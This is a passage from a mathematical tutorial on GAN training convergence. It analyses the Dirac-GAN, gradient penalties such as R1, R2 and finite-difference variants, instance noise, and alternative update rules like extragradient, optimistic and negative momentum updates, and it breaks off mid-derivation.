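With the Wasserstein loss, the eigenvalues for these two parameters are ±2σi, so training cycles. With the standard loss and σ = 1, they are about −0.75 ± 0.66i, so the original GAN converges locally on the same data. The limit on the critic's slope doesn't prevent the cycling, because critics near the equilibrium are almost flat and already satisfy it.

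### Penalties that pull the slope towards zero

The problem with WGAN-GP is the non-zero target, as we can see by expanding its penalty:

(|ψ| − g₀)² = ψ² − 2g₀|ψ| + g₀².

The term ψ² pulls the slope towards zero and damps the rotation. The term −2g₀|ψ| pushes it away from zero and has a kink there, which makes the critic's gradient jump. If g₀ is zero, only the damping remains. The slope then changes at the rate θ − γψ, and the eigenvalues solve

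μ² + γμ + 1 = 0.

Both have negative real parts for every γ > 0.

| Method on the Dirac-GAN | Rate of change of a small positive slope ψ, for θ near 0 | Converges locally? |
|---|---|---|
| WGAN | θ | no |
| WGAN-GP | θ − γψ + γg₀ | no |
| DRAGAN | about θ/2 − γψ + γg₀ | no |
| Wasserstein loss, zero-centred penalty | θ − γψ | yes |

A zero-centred penalty also changes what the generator minimises. The critic's best slope for a given θ is θ/γ instead of ±g₀, so a generator trained against this critic descends the parabola θ²/(2γ) instead of |θ|. This objective no longer estimates the Wasserstein distance, but its gradient shrinks to zero as the generator approaches the data, so the generator can stop there.

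Mescheder and colleagues extend this to general GANs with the Wasserstein loss and a squared-gradient penalty at real samples (R1) or generated samples (R2). The damping then comes entirely from the penalty, which acts on the perpendicular slopes that cause the convergence failure for low-dimensional data.

The proof for the standard loss needs one change to cover the Wasserstein loss. Adding a constant to the critic does not change the Wasserstein loss, so the equilibrium critic must have zero slope at real samples but need not score them zero. Every change to the critic's parameters must either keep the slope at real samples zero or increase the average squared slope to second order. If this condition holds, the generator can reproduce the data, and the critic can detect every small error in the generator, then simultaneous and alternating gradient descent converge locally for small enough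 learning rates.

The penalty need not apply at real or generated samples. Kim, Park and Hwang (2018), in *Local Stability and Performance of Simple Gradient Penalty μ-Wasserstein GAN*, studied the penalty

(ρ/2) ∫ |∇D(x)|² dμ(x),

where the measure μ determines which points count and how much. In the Dirac-GAN any choice of points works, provided their total weight stays positive near the equilibrium and varies smoothly.

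The choice matters in the earlier example with data uniform on [−1, 1], the generator θz and the critic ψx². Without a penalty, the Wasserstein loss gives eigenvalues of ±2i/3 there, and training cycles. Let m be the integral of x² under μ at the equilibrium. With the penalty, the eigenvalues are

−2ρm ± √(4ρ²m² − 4/9).

Training converges if m is positive. Placing the penalty only at x = 0 gives m = 0 and no damping, because the critic's slope 2ψx is zero there for every ψ. Spreading the penalty over the data gives m = 1/3. With ρ = 1, both eigenvalues are then −2/3, so the rotation disappears.

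Kim and colleagues give a general proof of local stability for infinitely small steps. Besides conditions on the networks like those above, they require the penalised points at equilibrium to cover the data's support, or at least to be enough to detect every relevant change in the critic's slopes. The equilibrium critic must also be flat at all penalised points. The theorem allows penalties at real samples, generated samples, and the interpolated points that WGAN-GP uses, so WGAN-GP's choice of points is compatible with convergence if the target slope is zero.

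### Why WGAN-GP may work anyway

Gulrajani and colleagues successfully trained many different architectures with WGAN-GP. Mescheder and colleagues left a theoretical analysis of this success to future research, but suggested that WGAN-GP may converge to energy solutions, where the critic forms a valley along the data. This valley can damp the training dynamics even with the linear loss. In their experiment with data on a circle, WGAN-GP ended with a critic of this shape.

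Mescheder and colleagues suggest that the energy solutions of WGAN-GP are ill-conditioned, and the geometry of the penalty makes this plausible. The straight line between two points on a circle runs through the inside, so most penalised points are off the data. A critic whose score equals the distance from the circle has slope 1 at nearly all of these points, and it forms a valley along the circle. An energy solution must also be smooth and flat at the bottom of the valley. If the slope rises from 0 to 1 within a distance w, the curvature there is about 1/w, so a narrow valley requires a small learning rate. The Dirac-GAN with a linear critic has no such solution, since a straight line cannot form a valley.

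WGAN-GP may also fail to converge without anyone noticing. In the planar example with five critic steps, the generator circles at a distance of about 0.45. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, usually scaled to lie between −1 and 1. An error of total length 0.45, spread evenly over these values, changes each by about 0.008, or roughly one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. This calculation shows only that a persistent orbit could be invisible, because in a real network the error may be uneven and the size of the orbit also depends on how strongly the parameters move the samples.

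## Noise and gradient penalties that restore convergence

The Dirac-GAN circles its equilibrium because the discriminator's slope has no effect on the score of the only real data point. Noise and gradient penalties both restore local convergence. Noise spreads the samples out, so the slope affects real scores. A gradient penalty leaves the samples unchanged and pulls the slope towards zero directly.

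### Instance noise

Instance noise is independent Gaussian noise added to every real and generated sample before the discriminator scores it. Casper Kaae Sønderby and colleagues proposed it in 2016 to make the real and generated distributions overlap, so that the divergence between them is well defined. Mescheder and colleagues point out that this overlap does not explain how the noise affects the gradient steps.

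On the Dirac-GAN, noise with standard deviation σ turns both point masses into Gaussians. The eigenvalues are therefore those of the thin Gaussians with s = σ:

μ = f″(0)σ² ± √(f″(0)²σ⁴ − f′(0)²).

Both have negative real parts for every σ > 0, so simultaneous and alternating descent converge locally if the learning rate is small enough.

The expression under the root is zero at the critical noise level

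σ² = |f′(0)|/|f″(0)|,

which is 2 for the standard loss. Below this level the parameters spiral inwards, and above it they approach the equilibrium without rotating. At exactly σ² = 2, both eigenvalues are −1/2. With the learning rate h = 2, the factor 1 + hμ is then zero, and two simultaneous steps remove the whole error in the linear approximation. Mescheder and colleagues call this quadratic convergence, because the error that remains comes only from higher-order terms.

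Too much noise slows training. At σ² = 8, the eigenvalues are about −0.06 and −3.94. The discriminator's slope decays so fast that it stays close to zero, which leaves the generator with a weak gradient.

The critical value of 2 is specific to this example and cannot be used to choose the noise level for images. For instance, if we write the discriminator as D(x) = cψx, the critical level becomes 2/c, although the set of possible discriminators is the same.

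Noise also helps with data on a line segment, where the slope ψ across the segment had no damping. The noise adds σ² to both diagonal entries of K_DD, so ψ decays at the rate σ²/2. In general, noise gives the real and generated distributions densities that are positive everywhere. Nagarajan and Kolter's condition on the supports then holds, and their theorem applies if its other assumptions also hold.

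### What noise costs

With noise, the discriminator compares blurred data with blurred generator output. The correct generator is still an equilibrium, since equal distributions stay equal when we blur them in the same way. It is also still the only distribution that matches, because Gaussian blur never makes two different distributions identical. (Adding noise to the real samples alone would be a mistake, since the generator would then learn to produce blurred data.)

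The practical problem is fine detail. Blurring shrinks a ripple of wavelength ℓ in the density by the factor

exp(−2π²σ²/ℓ²).

A ripple with a wavelength of 4σ keeps 29% of its height, and one of 2σ keeps only 0.7%. With limited samples, the discriminator can hardly detect such small differences, so the generator may get details of this size wrong without receiving a useful correction.

The noise has a second drawback. Training draws it at random, whereas the eigenvalues describe an average over all possible noise. Suppose the generator of the Dirac-GAN is already on the target. One noisy real sample and one noisy generated sample then give the discriminator's slope ψ a gradient with two parts: an average of −σ²ψ/2, which is the damping, and a random part with a standard deviation of about 0.71σ. For σ = ψ = 0.1, the damping is 0.0005 and the standard deviation is 0.07. Making the random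 part as small as the damping would require averaging about 20,000 such pairs.

The random part does not disappear at the equilibrium either, so with a fixed learning rate the parameters keep jittering around it, even though all the real samples are identical. Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) raise the same objection for images in *Stabilizing Training of Generative Adversarial Networks through Regularization*. They argue that noise in a high-dimensional space adds so much variance that counteracting it takes a computationally demanding or impractical number of samples.

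### From noise to a gradient penalty

Roth and colleagues avoided sampling the noise by calculating its average effect. For small σ, the average of a smooth function g over noisy copies of x is approximately

E[g(x + σε)] ≈ g(x) + (σ²/2) Δg(x),

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and Δg, the Laplacian, is the sum of the second derivatives of g in all input directions. The first-order term drops out because the noise averages to zero.

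The training objective contains f(D) at generated samples and f(−D) at real ones. By the chain rule, their Laplacians are

Δf(D) = f″(D)|∇D|² + f′(D)ΔD,

Δf(−D) = f″(−D)|∇D|² − f′(−D)ΔD.

The terms with ΔD are expensive to compute for a deep network, but they cancel if the discriminator is optimal. At every point, the density of generated samples times f′(D) then equals the density of real samples times f′(−D). What remains of the correction is

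(σ²/2) · (E[f″(D)|∇D|²] + E[f″(−D)|∇D|²]),

with the first average over generated samples and the second over real ones. Since f″ is negative, this lowers the discriminator's objective wherever its score has a steep slope. To first order in σ², then, noise acts as a penalty on the squared gradient.

Roth and colleagues carried out this expansion for a whole family of GAN losses. For the standard loss they expanded the probability that a sample is real instead of the score. In the sign convention used here, their penalty is

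(σ²/2) · (E[s(−D(G(z)))² |∇D(G(z))|²] + E[s(D(x))² |∇D(x)|²]),

where s(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). These weights differ from the factors f″ above, but the two versions agree when the discriminator is optimal.

At the equilibrium all scores are zero and every weight is 1/4. On the Dirac-GAN the penalty is then σ²ψ²/4, and the slope ψ decays at the rate σ²/2. Explicit noise produces the same damping on average, but with random fluctuations.

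Roth and colleagues describe the step from the expansion to the penalty as heuristic. The Laplacians cancel only near the optimal discriminator, and an optimal discriminator may not exist when the distributions don't overlap, as in the Dirac-GAN. The weights are also smallest where the discriminator is most confident, so the penalty almost vanishes if the discriminator separates real from generated samples easily. For example, a real sample with a score of −5 has a weight of about 0.00004.

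Roth and colleagues apply the penalty only to the discriminator. If the generator minimised the same penalised objective, its updates would push samples towards regions where the discriminator's gradient is large, which destabilises training close to convergence. Computing the penalty made training about 1.4 times slower.

They also recommend starting with a strong penalty and weakening it during training, by default lowering σ² from 2 to 0.02. On the Dirac-GAN, this would reduce the largest stable learning rate for simultaneous descent from 4 to 0.04, so the penalty must not fade much faster than the learning rate.

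One of their tests used data with no density, drawn from seven narrow Gaussians arranged around a circle in a plane embedded in three dimensions. Unregularised training collapsed in every run after about 50,000 iterations, while penalised training continued well beyond 200,000. They attribute the collapse to the discriminator concentrating on ever smaller differences. The test shows that the penalty stabilises training on data confined to a plane, but not that missing damping near the equilibrium caused the collapse.

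### R1 and R2

Mescheder and colleagues removed the weights and split the penalty into two simpler ones:

R1 = (γ/2) · E[|∇D(x)|²], averaged over real samples,

R2 = (γ/2) · E[|∇D(G(z))|²], averaged over generated samples.

The discriminator now maximises L − R1 or L − R2, and the generator minimises L as before. Both penalties are zero-centred.

On the Dirac-GAN the slope is ψ everywhere, so R1 and R2 both equal γψ²/2. The vector field becomes

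v(θ, ψ) = (−ψ f′(ψθ), θ f′(ψθ) − γψ),

and the Jacobian at the equilibrium is

J = ( 0  −f′(0) ; f′(0)  −γ ).

Its eigenvalues solve μ² + γμ + f′(0)² = 0, which gives

μ = −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²).

Both eigenvalues have negative real parts for every γ > 0. The rotation disappears at γ = 2f′(0). For the standard loss, this is γ = 1, which corresponds to the critical noise level σ² = 2.

The table shows the factor by which the slowest part of the error changes at each step of simultaneous descent with the standard loss and h = 0.1.

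| Penalty strength γ | Eigenvalues | Factor per step | Steps to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ± 0.50i | 1.00125 | never |
| 0.01 | −0.005 ± 0.50i | 1.00075 | never |
| 0.1 | −0.05 ± 0.50i | 0.996 | 184 |
| 1 | −0.5 (twice) | 0.95 | 14 |
| 10 | −0.025 and −9.97 | 0.9975 | 276 |

A penalty weight of γ = 0.01 is too small for the learning rate h = 0.1. Simultaneous gradient steps drift away from the equilibrium, and the penalty's damping outweighs this drift only if γ is above h/4, which is 0.025 here.

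A penalty of γ = 10 is too strong. The slope quickly settles near θf′(0)/γ, where the discriminator's gradient and the penalty balance. The generator then approaches the target at a rate of only f′(0)²/γ = 0.025.

The Dirac-GAN also converges from distant starting points if the steps are infinitely small. The two terms that cancelled without a penalty still cancel, which leaves

d/dt (θ² + ψ²) = −2γψ².

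The distance from the equilibrium therefore never grows. It stops shrinking when ψ is zero, but unless θ is also zero, the discriminator's gradient immediately moves ψ away from zero. The distance cannot stay at any positive value, so the parameters converge to the equilibrium.

R1 and R2 differ when the discriminator is curved. Take the quadratic discriminator D(x) = ψ₁x² + ψ₂x, whose equilibria are unstable without a penalty if ψ₁ is negative and the score has a hill at the data point. With the standard loss and R1, the Jacobian for θ and ψ₂ is

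J = ( −ψ₁  −1/2 ; 1/2  −γ ),

and both eigenvalues have negative real parts if ψ₁ is above −γ and also above −1/(4γ). R1 therefore stabilises gentle hills, but a very strong penalty stabilises fewer of them. At γ = 10, ψ₁ must be above −0.025.

R2 changes the lower-left entry from 1/2 to 1/2 − 2γψ₁, because the discriminator's slope at the generated sample depends on where that sample is. The second condition disappears, and ψ₁ only has to be above −γ. R1 keeps the slope at zero at the data point, but the slope is still nonzero at a generated sample slightly to one side, which is where R2 acts on it.

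### A convergence theorem for data without a density

Mescheder and colleagues proved, under three assumptions, that either penalty makes general GANs converge locally, including those whose data lie on a low-dimensional surface.

1. The generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly, and the equilibrium discriminator is zero on the data and in some neighbourhood around them.
2. The loss satisfies f′(0) ≠ 0 and f″(0) < 0.
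3. Near the equilibrium, the correct generators and the equivalent discriminators each form a smooth family, and the objective responds to any step away from these families in the way described below.

The generator's family contains all θ that reproduce the data distribution. The discriminator's family contains all ψ for which

h(ψ) = E[D(x)² + |∇D(x)|²]

is zero, with the average taken over the data. In other words, both the score and its slope must be zero at the real samples. The slope term is essential. Without it, every ψ in the Dirac-GAN would count as an equivalent discriminator, including all those that push a perfect generator off the target.

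The third assumption requires h to curve upwards along any direction that leaves the discriminator's family. This holds in the Dirac-GAN, where h(ψ) is ψ². The assumption also requires any step of the generator away from its family to change the average of ∇ψD over the generated samples in proportion to the size of the step, so the discriminator can detect every small error. The linear discriminator for data on [−1, 1] fails this second requirement with or without a penalty.

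Under these assumptions, simultaneous and alternating descent with R1 or R2 converge to the two families if they start close enough to the equilibrium and the learning rate is small enough. Convergence is at least linear, so the remaining distance shrinks at least geometrically with the number of steps. The assumptions do not require the data to have a density or nearby generators to have the same support as the data.

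### How the proof works

The penalty adds one matrix to the Jacobian. The lower right block, which was 2f″(0)K_DD, becomes

2f″(0) K_DD − L_DD, with L_DD = γ · E[(∇ψ∇xD)(∇ψ∇xD)ᵀ].

L_DD measures how strongly changes to the discriminator's parameters affect its slope at real samples. It is the same for R1 and R2 because real and generated samples have the same distribution at equilibrium. R2 also depends on the generator's parameters, but this does not affect the Jacobian because the equilibrium discriminator is flat around the data.

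Let q be a change to the discriminator's parameters and δ(x) the resulting change in the score of x. The new block damps this change according to

2f″(0) · E[δ(x)²] − γ · E[|∇δ(x)|²].

The first term, which is present even without the penalty, is zero for any change to the discriminator that leaves its score at zero on all real data. The second term, which the penalty adds, is negative whenever such a change gives the discriminator a nonzero slope at the data, so the penalty damps the changes that caused the convergence failure.

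The line segment with the discriminator ax + ψy shows this directly. With R1 and the standard loss, the equations near the equilibrium become

da/dt = −(1/6 + γ)a,  dθ/dt = −ψ/2,  dψ/dt = θ/2 − γψ.

The slope a along the segment was already damped. The pair θ and ψ, which used to circle, now has the eigenvalues of the penalised Dirac-GAN. If we also gave the discriminator a constant term b, the penalty would not act on b, but K_DD would, because b changes the scores of real samples.

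Some changes to the discriminator affect neither term. They keep the score and its slope at zero at the real samples, so they give the generator no gradient. By the assumption on h, they only move the discriminator within its family of equivalent solutions. This argument replaces the step in Nagarajan and Kolter's proof that fails when the data has no density.

After removing the directions along the two families, Mescheder and colleagues are left with a matrix of the form

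( 0  −Bᵀ ; B  −Q ).

Here Q is positive definite, so it damps every remaining change to the discriminator, and B maps every remaining generator error to a nonzero effect on the discriminator. Nagarajan and Kolter's argument for unpenalised training then applies, and all eigenvalues have negative real parts.

The paper's supplement also shows that the imaginary parts of these eigenvalues cannot exceed the largest singular value of B, however strong the penalty is. For real eigenvalues, it gives a guaranteed convergence rate that falls as the largest eigenvalue of Q grows. On the Dirac-GAN with γ = 10, this bound is −0.0249 and the actual value is −0.0251. An excessive penalty may therefore slow convergence in larger GANs too.

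The equilibria form families, so parameters approaching a family may also move along it, possibly out of the region where the linear approximation is valid. But the movement along the family at each step is at most a constant times the remaining distance to it. These distances shrink geometrically, so the total movement along the family is finite, and it is small if training starts close enough.

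The proof extends to any weighted average of R1 and R2. It also covers the penalty of Roth and colleagues, because it only requires the weights to be positive where the score is zero.

### The relativistic pairing loss

Huang and colleagues extended the theorem to the relativistic pairing loss, E[f(D(G(z)) − D(x))], which they use because it counteracts mode collapse. Without a penalty, this loss has the same vector field on the Dirac-GAN as the original objective, so the parameters circle the equilibrium instead of converging to it.

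The same happens on the line segment. If u and u′ are the positions of a generated and a real sample along it, the loss depends on them through f(a(u − u′) + ψθ). Let m be the average of f′ over all pairs. Then θ changes at the rate −ψm and ψ at the rate θm, so (θ, ψ) circles the origin however a changes.

Adding R1 or R2 to the Dirac-GAN contributes −γψ to the discriminator's update, and the eigenvalues are again −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²). (Huang and colleagues print f′(0) without the square, but their Jacobian gives the formula with it.)

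For general GANs they had to change the assumptions slightly. The pairing loss depends only on differences between scores, so the equilibrium discriminator may have any constant value C around the data instead of zero. The function that defines equivalent discriminators becomes

h(ψ) = E[(D(x) − D(y))² + |∇D(x)|²],

where x and y are independent real samples. The damping of a change q is then

f″(0) · E[(δ(x) − δ(y))²] − γ · E[|∇δ(x)|²].

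This is zero only if δ has the same value at all real samples and zero slope there. Such a change only moves the discriminator along its family of equivalent solutions, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Training with the pairing loss therefore converges locally at a linear rate with R1, R2 or both.

The formula also shows that, without the penalty, the pairing loss provides less damping than the standard loss. The pairing loss uses the average of (δ(x) − δ(y))², which is twice the variance of δ over the data, whereas the standard loss uses twice the average of δ². On the line segment, the slope a decays at the rate 1/24 with the pairing loss and 1/6 with the standard loss. The penalty adds γ to both rates.

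The free constant C does not affect the generator, but in a large network it may drift to very large values and cause trouble. *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a small penalty on (D(x) + D(G(z)))². At the equilibrium this term equals 4C², so the penalty selects the solution with C = 0.

### Penalties from finite differences

R1 and R2 are awkward to compute for very large networks. Training has to differentiate the score with respect to the input, then differentiate the squared norm of that gradient with respect to the discriminator's parameters. In early 2025, much of the software for large transformers, including the fast attention implementation FlashAttention, did not support this second differentiation.

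Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, replaced the gradient with a difference between two scores. They add a little Gaussian noise ε to a real sample and penalise

(D(x) − D(x + ε))².

This requires only one more evaluation of the discriminator and ordinary differentiation. Later versions divide the square by σ², the variance of the noise in each coordinate.

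To see why this estimates the squared gradient, note that for small noise

D(x + ε) − D(x) ≈ ε · ∇D(x).

The right-hand side is a sum of independent Gaussian terms, with mean zero and variance σ²|∇D(x)|². The average of its square equals this variance, so

E[(D(x) − D(x + ε))²]/σ² ≈ |∇D(x)|².

Because the noise points in all directions, the estimate includes slopes perpendicular to the data.

An estimate from a single noise vector has a standard deviation of √2 times the correct value, regardless of the number of dimensions. Averaging over a batch reduces this error. Lin and colleagues trained on images in batches of 9,062, which would reduce it to about 1.5% of the correct value if the slopes were similar at all samples.

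Both methods add noise to samples, but the finite-difference penalty avoids the main drawback of instance noise. With instance noise, the first-order change in the score is a random disturbance that hides a much smaller damping effect. The finite-difference penalty instead uses the square of this change. If the discriminator is constant, the difference is zero for every ε, so the penalty causes no jitter at such an equilibrium.

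For a linear discriminator the estimate is exact on average, so the Dirac-GAN has the same eigenvalues as with R1. For a curved discriminator, the penalty also depends on the curvature. With D(x) = ψ₁x² + ψ₂x and data at 0, its average is

ψ₂² + 3σ²ψ₁².

The second term reduces curvature around the data. When the input has many dimensions, the corresponding term includes the square of the Laplacian, which sums the curvatures in all input directions, so σ may have to be very small to keep this term from dominating.

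Mescheder and colleagues did not state their theorem for finite differences, but its argument still applies if the equilibrium discriminator is constant everywhere. The penalty then damps every change δ for which δ(x + ε) differs from δ(x), including every change with a nonzero slope at the data. If the discriminator is constant only near the data, the Gaussian noise sometimes moves points outside that region, and the penalty may shift the equilibrium slightly.

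Lin and colleagues used the penalty to train a generator and a discriminator with about 8 billion parameters each. Without it, the discriminator's loss quickly approached zero, meaning that it separated real from generated samples almost perfectly, and the generator produced plain coloured images. This supports the penalty as a practical tool but provides little evidence about damping near an equilibrium, which this training never reached.

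Their formula does not divide by σ², so the strength of the penalty depends on the noise. They multiply the penalty by 100 and set σ to 0.01 for images and 0.1 for videos. If σ is the standard deviation, as in later papers, then γ/2 is 0.01 for images and 1 for videos, which makes the penalty 100 times as strong for videos.

*Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026) includes the division by σ² and combines finite-difference versions of R1 and R2 with the relativistic pairing loss. *Adversarial Flow Models* uses the same combination with σ = 0.01 and applies the penalties to only a quarter of each batch, with no loss of performance. *VDOT++* (2026), a method for generating videos in a few steps, penalises only real samples, with σ = 0.1 and a weight of 30.

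*AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report on virtual worlds for training agents, computes the exact penalties without differentiating twice through the whole discriminator. Its discriminator consists of a large fixed network B followed by a small trainable head. One backward pass gives the input gradient g, and forward-mode differentiation through B then gives v = Ag, where A is the Jacobian of B. Because B is fixed, the gradient of |g|² with respect to the head's parameters equals the gradient of twice the head's directional derivative along v, with v held constant, so only the head needs second derivatives.

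The convergence theorem applies to such a discriminator only if the head alone can detect every small generator error. If the features from B do not reflect an error, training cannot correct it, even with an exact penalty.

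## Changing the update rule instead of the discriminator's objective

Instance noise and gradient penalties change what the discriminator optimises. Other methods keep its objective and change how one or both players move. The Dirac-GAN is a convenient test for them, because near its equilibrium training is a pure rotation. With b = f′(0),

dθ/dt = −bψ,  dψ/dt = bθ.

If we combine the two parameters into one complex number, w = θ + iψ, this becomes dw/dt = ibw. A simultaneous step with learning rate h multiplies w by 1 + ia, where a = hb. Each update rule has its own multiplier and converges locally if the multiplier's absolute value is below 1. Rules that also use earlier steps have several multipliers, all of which must have absolute values below 1. For the standard loss, b = 1/2, so h = 0.1 gives a = 0.05.

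### The outward push of finite steps

*On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (Rosca, 2023) uses the term discretisation drift for the difference between gradient steps and the continuous path they approximate. For simultaneous steps on the Dirac-GAN, this drift is the outward push at the rate hb²/2.

Alternating steps have a drift too. Applying the formula of Rosca and colleagues to the Dirac-GAN, with the generator moving first, gives

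dθ/dt = −bψ + (hb²/2)θ,  dψ/dt = bθ − (hb²/2)ψ.

The drift moves the generator outwards and the discriminator inwards at the same rate. The two effects cancel over a full orbit, so alternating steps stay on a closed curve.

A more accurate integrator would remove most of the drift, but training would then follow the circle. Rosca and colleagues use the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which combines four gradient evaluations per step, as a nearly drift-free baseline. On the Dirac-GAN, its squared multiplier is 1 − a⁶/72 + a⁸/576, so at h = 0.1, halving the distance to the equilibrium would take about six billion steps. To converge in a reasonable time, an update rule has to deviate inward from the continuous path.

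### Unequal learning rates

A popular remedy is to let the discriminator learn faster than the generator. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proved that this leads to a local Nash equilibrium under certain assumptions. On the Dirac-GAN, a discriminator that learns τ times as fast changes the Jacobian to

J = ( 0  −b ; τb  0 ),

with eigenvalues ±ib√τ. The rotation speeds up, but there is still no damping. The parameters now follow the ellipse on which τθ² + ψ² is constant. If training starts at θ = 1 with a flat discriminator, the generator still swings all the way to −1, and the slope reaches √τ instead of 1. Simultaneous steps become less stable, since their squared multiplier rises from 1 + a² to 1 + τa².

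The theorem does not apply because it assumes that, for every fixed generator, training the discriminator alone leads to a stable end point that changes at most in proportion to the change in the generator. The Dirac-GAN has no such end point, because with θ fixed the discriminator's slope grows forever unless θ = 0, in which case it never moves. Mescheder and colleagues point out this violation, and in their simulations two time-scale updates did not help.

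The theorem also requires τ to grow without limit during training, but this does not make the example converge. If τ grows slowly, the product of the two swings stays roughly constant, and the generator's swing shrinks like τ^(−1/4) while the discriminator's grows like τ^(1/4). The generator approaches the data, but the discriminator's slope becomes ever steeper, which violates the theorem's separate assumption that all parameters stay bounded.

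Heusel and colleagues note that weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, can make the assumption about the discriminator hold. In the Dirac-GAN, the discriminator's only weight is its slope, so weight decay is identical to the R1 penalty and training converges. In a larger network, the weights are not the same as the slopes, so the two methods differ.

Fiez and Ratliff (2020) showed in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* that a finite learning-rate ratio τ is enough. They proved that a sufficiently regular stationary point is stable for all τ above some finite value if and only if it is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. At such a point, the objective curves strictly downwards in the discriminator's parameters, and strictly upwards in the generator's parameters when the discriminator always gives its best response. In one of their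 examples, a four-parameter game, the equilibrium is unstable at equal learning rates and stable for every τ above 2.

The Dirac-GAN's equilibrium is not of this kind, because the objective has no curvature at all in the discriminator's slope. Adding R1 with strength γ supplies the curvature, and the eigenvalues become

−τγ/2 ± √(τ²γ²/4 − τb²).

Both eigenvalues have negative real parts for every positive τ and γ, so a higher ratio τ multiplies damping that already exists. This speeds up convergence only up to a point. With the standard loss and γ = 0.3, the slowest part of the error decays at the rate 0.15 for τ = 1, 1.2 for τ = 8 and 1.07 for τ = 16. Fiez and Ratliff also found faster convergence with τ = 8 than with τ = 16 in their simulations.

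They found a similar optimum on images, training with the R1 penalty, the non-saturating loss and the RMSProp optimiser. They measured quality by Heusel and colleagues' Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of real and generated images in the features of an image classifier; lower is better. On CIFAR-10 with γ = 1, the FID after 150,000 updates was 24.6 for τ = 1, 21.1 for τ = 2, 19.5 for τ = 4 and 20.3 for τ = 8, averaged over three runs with the longest weight averaging they tried. This supports tuning the ratio in a GAN that already has a penalty, but is not evidence that the ratio can replace the penalty.

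### Extragradient and optimistic updates

The extragradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradients at the point it reaches, and then uses these gradients to update the original parameters. On the rotation, the trial step leads to (1 + ia)w, so the actual update is

w_new = w + ia(1 + ia)w = (1 − a² + ia)w.

The squared multiplier is

(1 − a²)² + a² = 1 − h²b² + h⁴b⁴,

which is below 1 whenever hb is below 1. With the standard loss, training converges locally for every h below 2.

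The source of the damping can be seen at θ = 0, when the generator passes the data. An ordinary step leaves the slope unchanged there, because the discriminator's gradient is zero. The trial step moves the generator on to −aψ, where the discriminator's gradient is nonzero and reduces the slope. In the equations for small h, the trial step adds damping of hb². The outward drift cancels half of this, leaving net damping of hb²/2.

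Extragradient's damping disappears as the learning rate h goes to zero. Halving the error takes 555 steps at h = 0.1 and about 55,000 at h = 0.01. At the best learning rate, about 1.4, it takes fewer than five. Extragradient is therefore most useful when the learning rate can be large.

Each extragradient update requires two gradient computations per player. Optimistic updates avoid the second one by reusing the previous gradient:

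w_new = w + h(2v − v_old).

This rule assumes that the gradient will change in the next step as it did in the last one. On the rotation, the multipliers λ solve

λ² − (1 + 2ia)λ + ia = 0.

For a up to 1/2, the larger one satisfies |λ|² = (1 + √(1 − 4a²))/2, which is approximately 1 − a². The damping is thus almost the same as with extragradient, with half the computation, but the maximum learning rate is lower. Optimistic updates converge for a below 1/√3, so h must be below about 1.15.

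### Negative momentum

Momentum adds β times the previous step to the current one. In single-network training, a positive β usually speeds up progress. When the parameters rotate around an equilibrium, it does harm because it keeps moving them in the old direction after the update direction has turned. Gauthier Gidel and co-workers proposed using a negative β in games.

Negative momentum is not enough for simultaneous steps. For small learning rates and β between −1 and 1, the larger squared multiplier is approximately

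1 + a²(1 + β)/(1 − β)³,

which is above 1. An exact test of the characteristic equation confirms that no choice of β makes simultaneous steps converge. With alternating steps, the multipliers solve

(λ − 1)²(λ − β)² + a²λ³ = 0,

and for small a the largest squared multiplier is approximately 1 + 2βa²/(1 − β)³. Any β between −1 and 0 then gives convergence, and β = −1/2 gives the most damping, about 30% of what extragradient provides. Positive momentum makes alternating steps, which would otherwise circle, spiral outwards.

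This matters for Adam, a widely used optimiser that averages past gradients. Heusel and colleagues describe Adam as a heavy ball rolling with friction and extend their convergence argument to it. Their argument relies on an energy, the sum of the ball's motion and its height, that always falls. A rotation has no such height. With friction κ, the heavy ball on the Dirac-GAN has eigenvalues that solve

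μ² + κμ − ib = 0,

and one of them has a positive real part for every κ. At κ = 1 and b = 1/2 it is about 0.14 + 0.39i. The heavy ball moves away from the equilibrium even with infinitely small steps.

### Penalising the players' own gradients

Consensus optimisation adds the penalty (γ/2)|v|² to the losses of both players, where v contains the gradients of both. It is the damped update rule that Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger used in 2017 on the ring of narrow Gaussians. Near an equilibrium, the Jacobian changes from J to J − γJᵀJ. On the Dirac-GAN this gives

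J = ( −γb²  −b ; b  −γb² ),

with eigenvalues −γb² ± ib. Both parameters now have damping, and the rotation speed is unchanged.

For a pure rotation, JᵀJ equals −J², so the penalty adds γJ² where extragradient adds hJ². Unlike extragradient, consensus optimisation can therefore damp the rotation strongly at a small learning rate. More generally, it converges locally for small learning rates if J is invertible at the equilibrium.

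The penalty has a serious drawback. It rewards small gradients wherever they occur, and gradients are also small at maxima and in regions where a player has stopped learning. Suppose that a single player wants to minimise cos θ. Ordinary gradient descent moves towards the minimum at θ = π. With the penalty and γ = 2, the parameter instead moves at the rate

sin θ · (1 − 2 cos θ).

From any start within 60 degrees of 0, it climbs to the maximum at 0 and stays there.

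Even the Dirac-GAN has a region where the penalty pushes the parameters away from the equilibrium. At θ = ψ = 1, it pushes both of them away, towards higher scores and vanishing gradients. Mescheder and colleagues write that false points of attraction are usually harmless in simple examples but can be a problem for deep networks.

Nagarajan and Kolter proposed a narrower penalty. Only the generator receives it, and it contains only the discriminator's gradient:

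(γ/2)|∇ψL|².

The generator thus prefers parameters at which the discriminator has little left to learn. They describe this as foresight and relate it to unrolled GANs, in which the generator takes the discriminator's next steps into account. A first-order expansion shows the connection. If the discriminator takes a step of size γ/2, the objective becomes

L(θ, ψ + (γ/2)∇ψL) ≈ L(θ, ψ) + (γ/2)|∇ψL|².

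On the Dirac-GAN the discriminator's gradient is approximately bθ, so the generator's equation becomes dθ/dt = −bψ − γb²θ. The eigenvalues solve

μ² + γb²μ + b² = 0.

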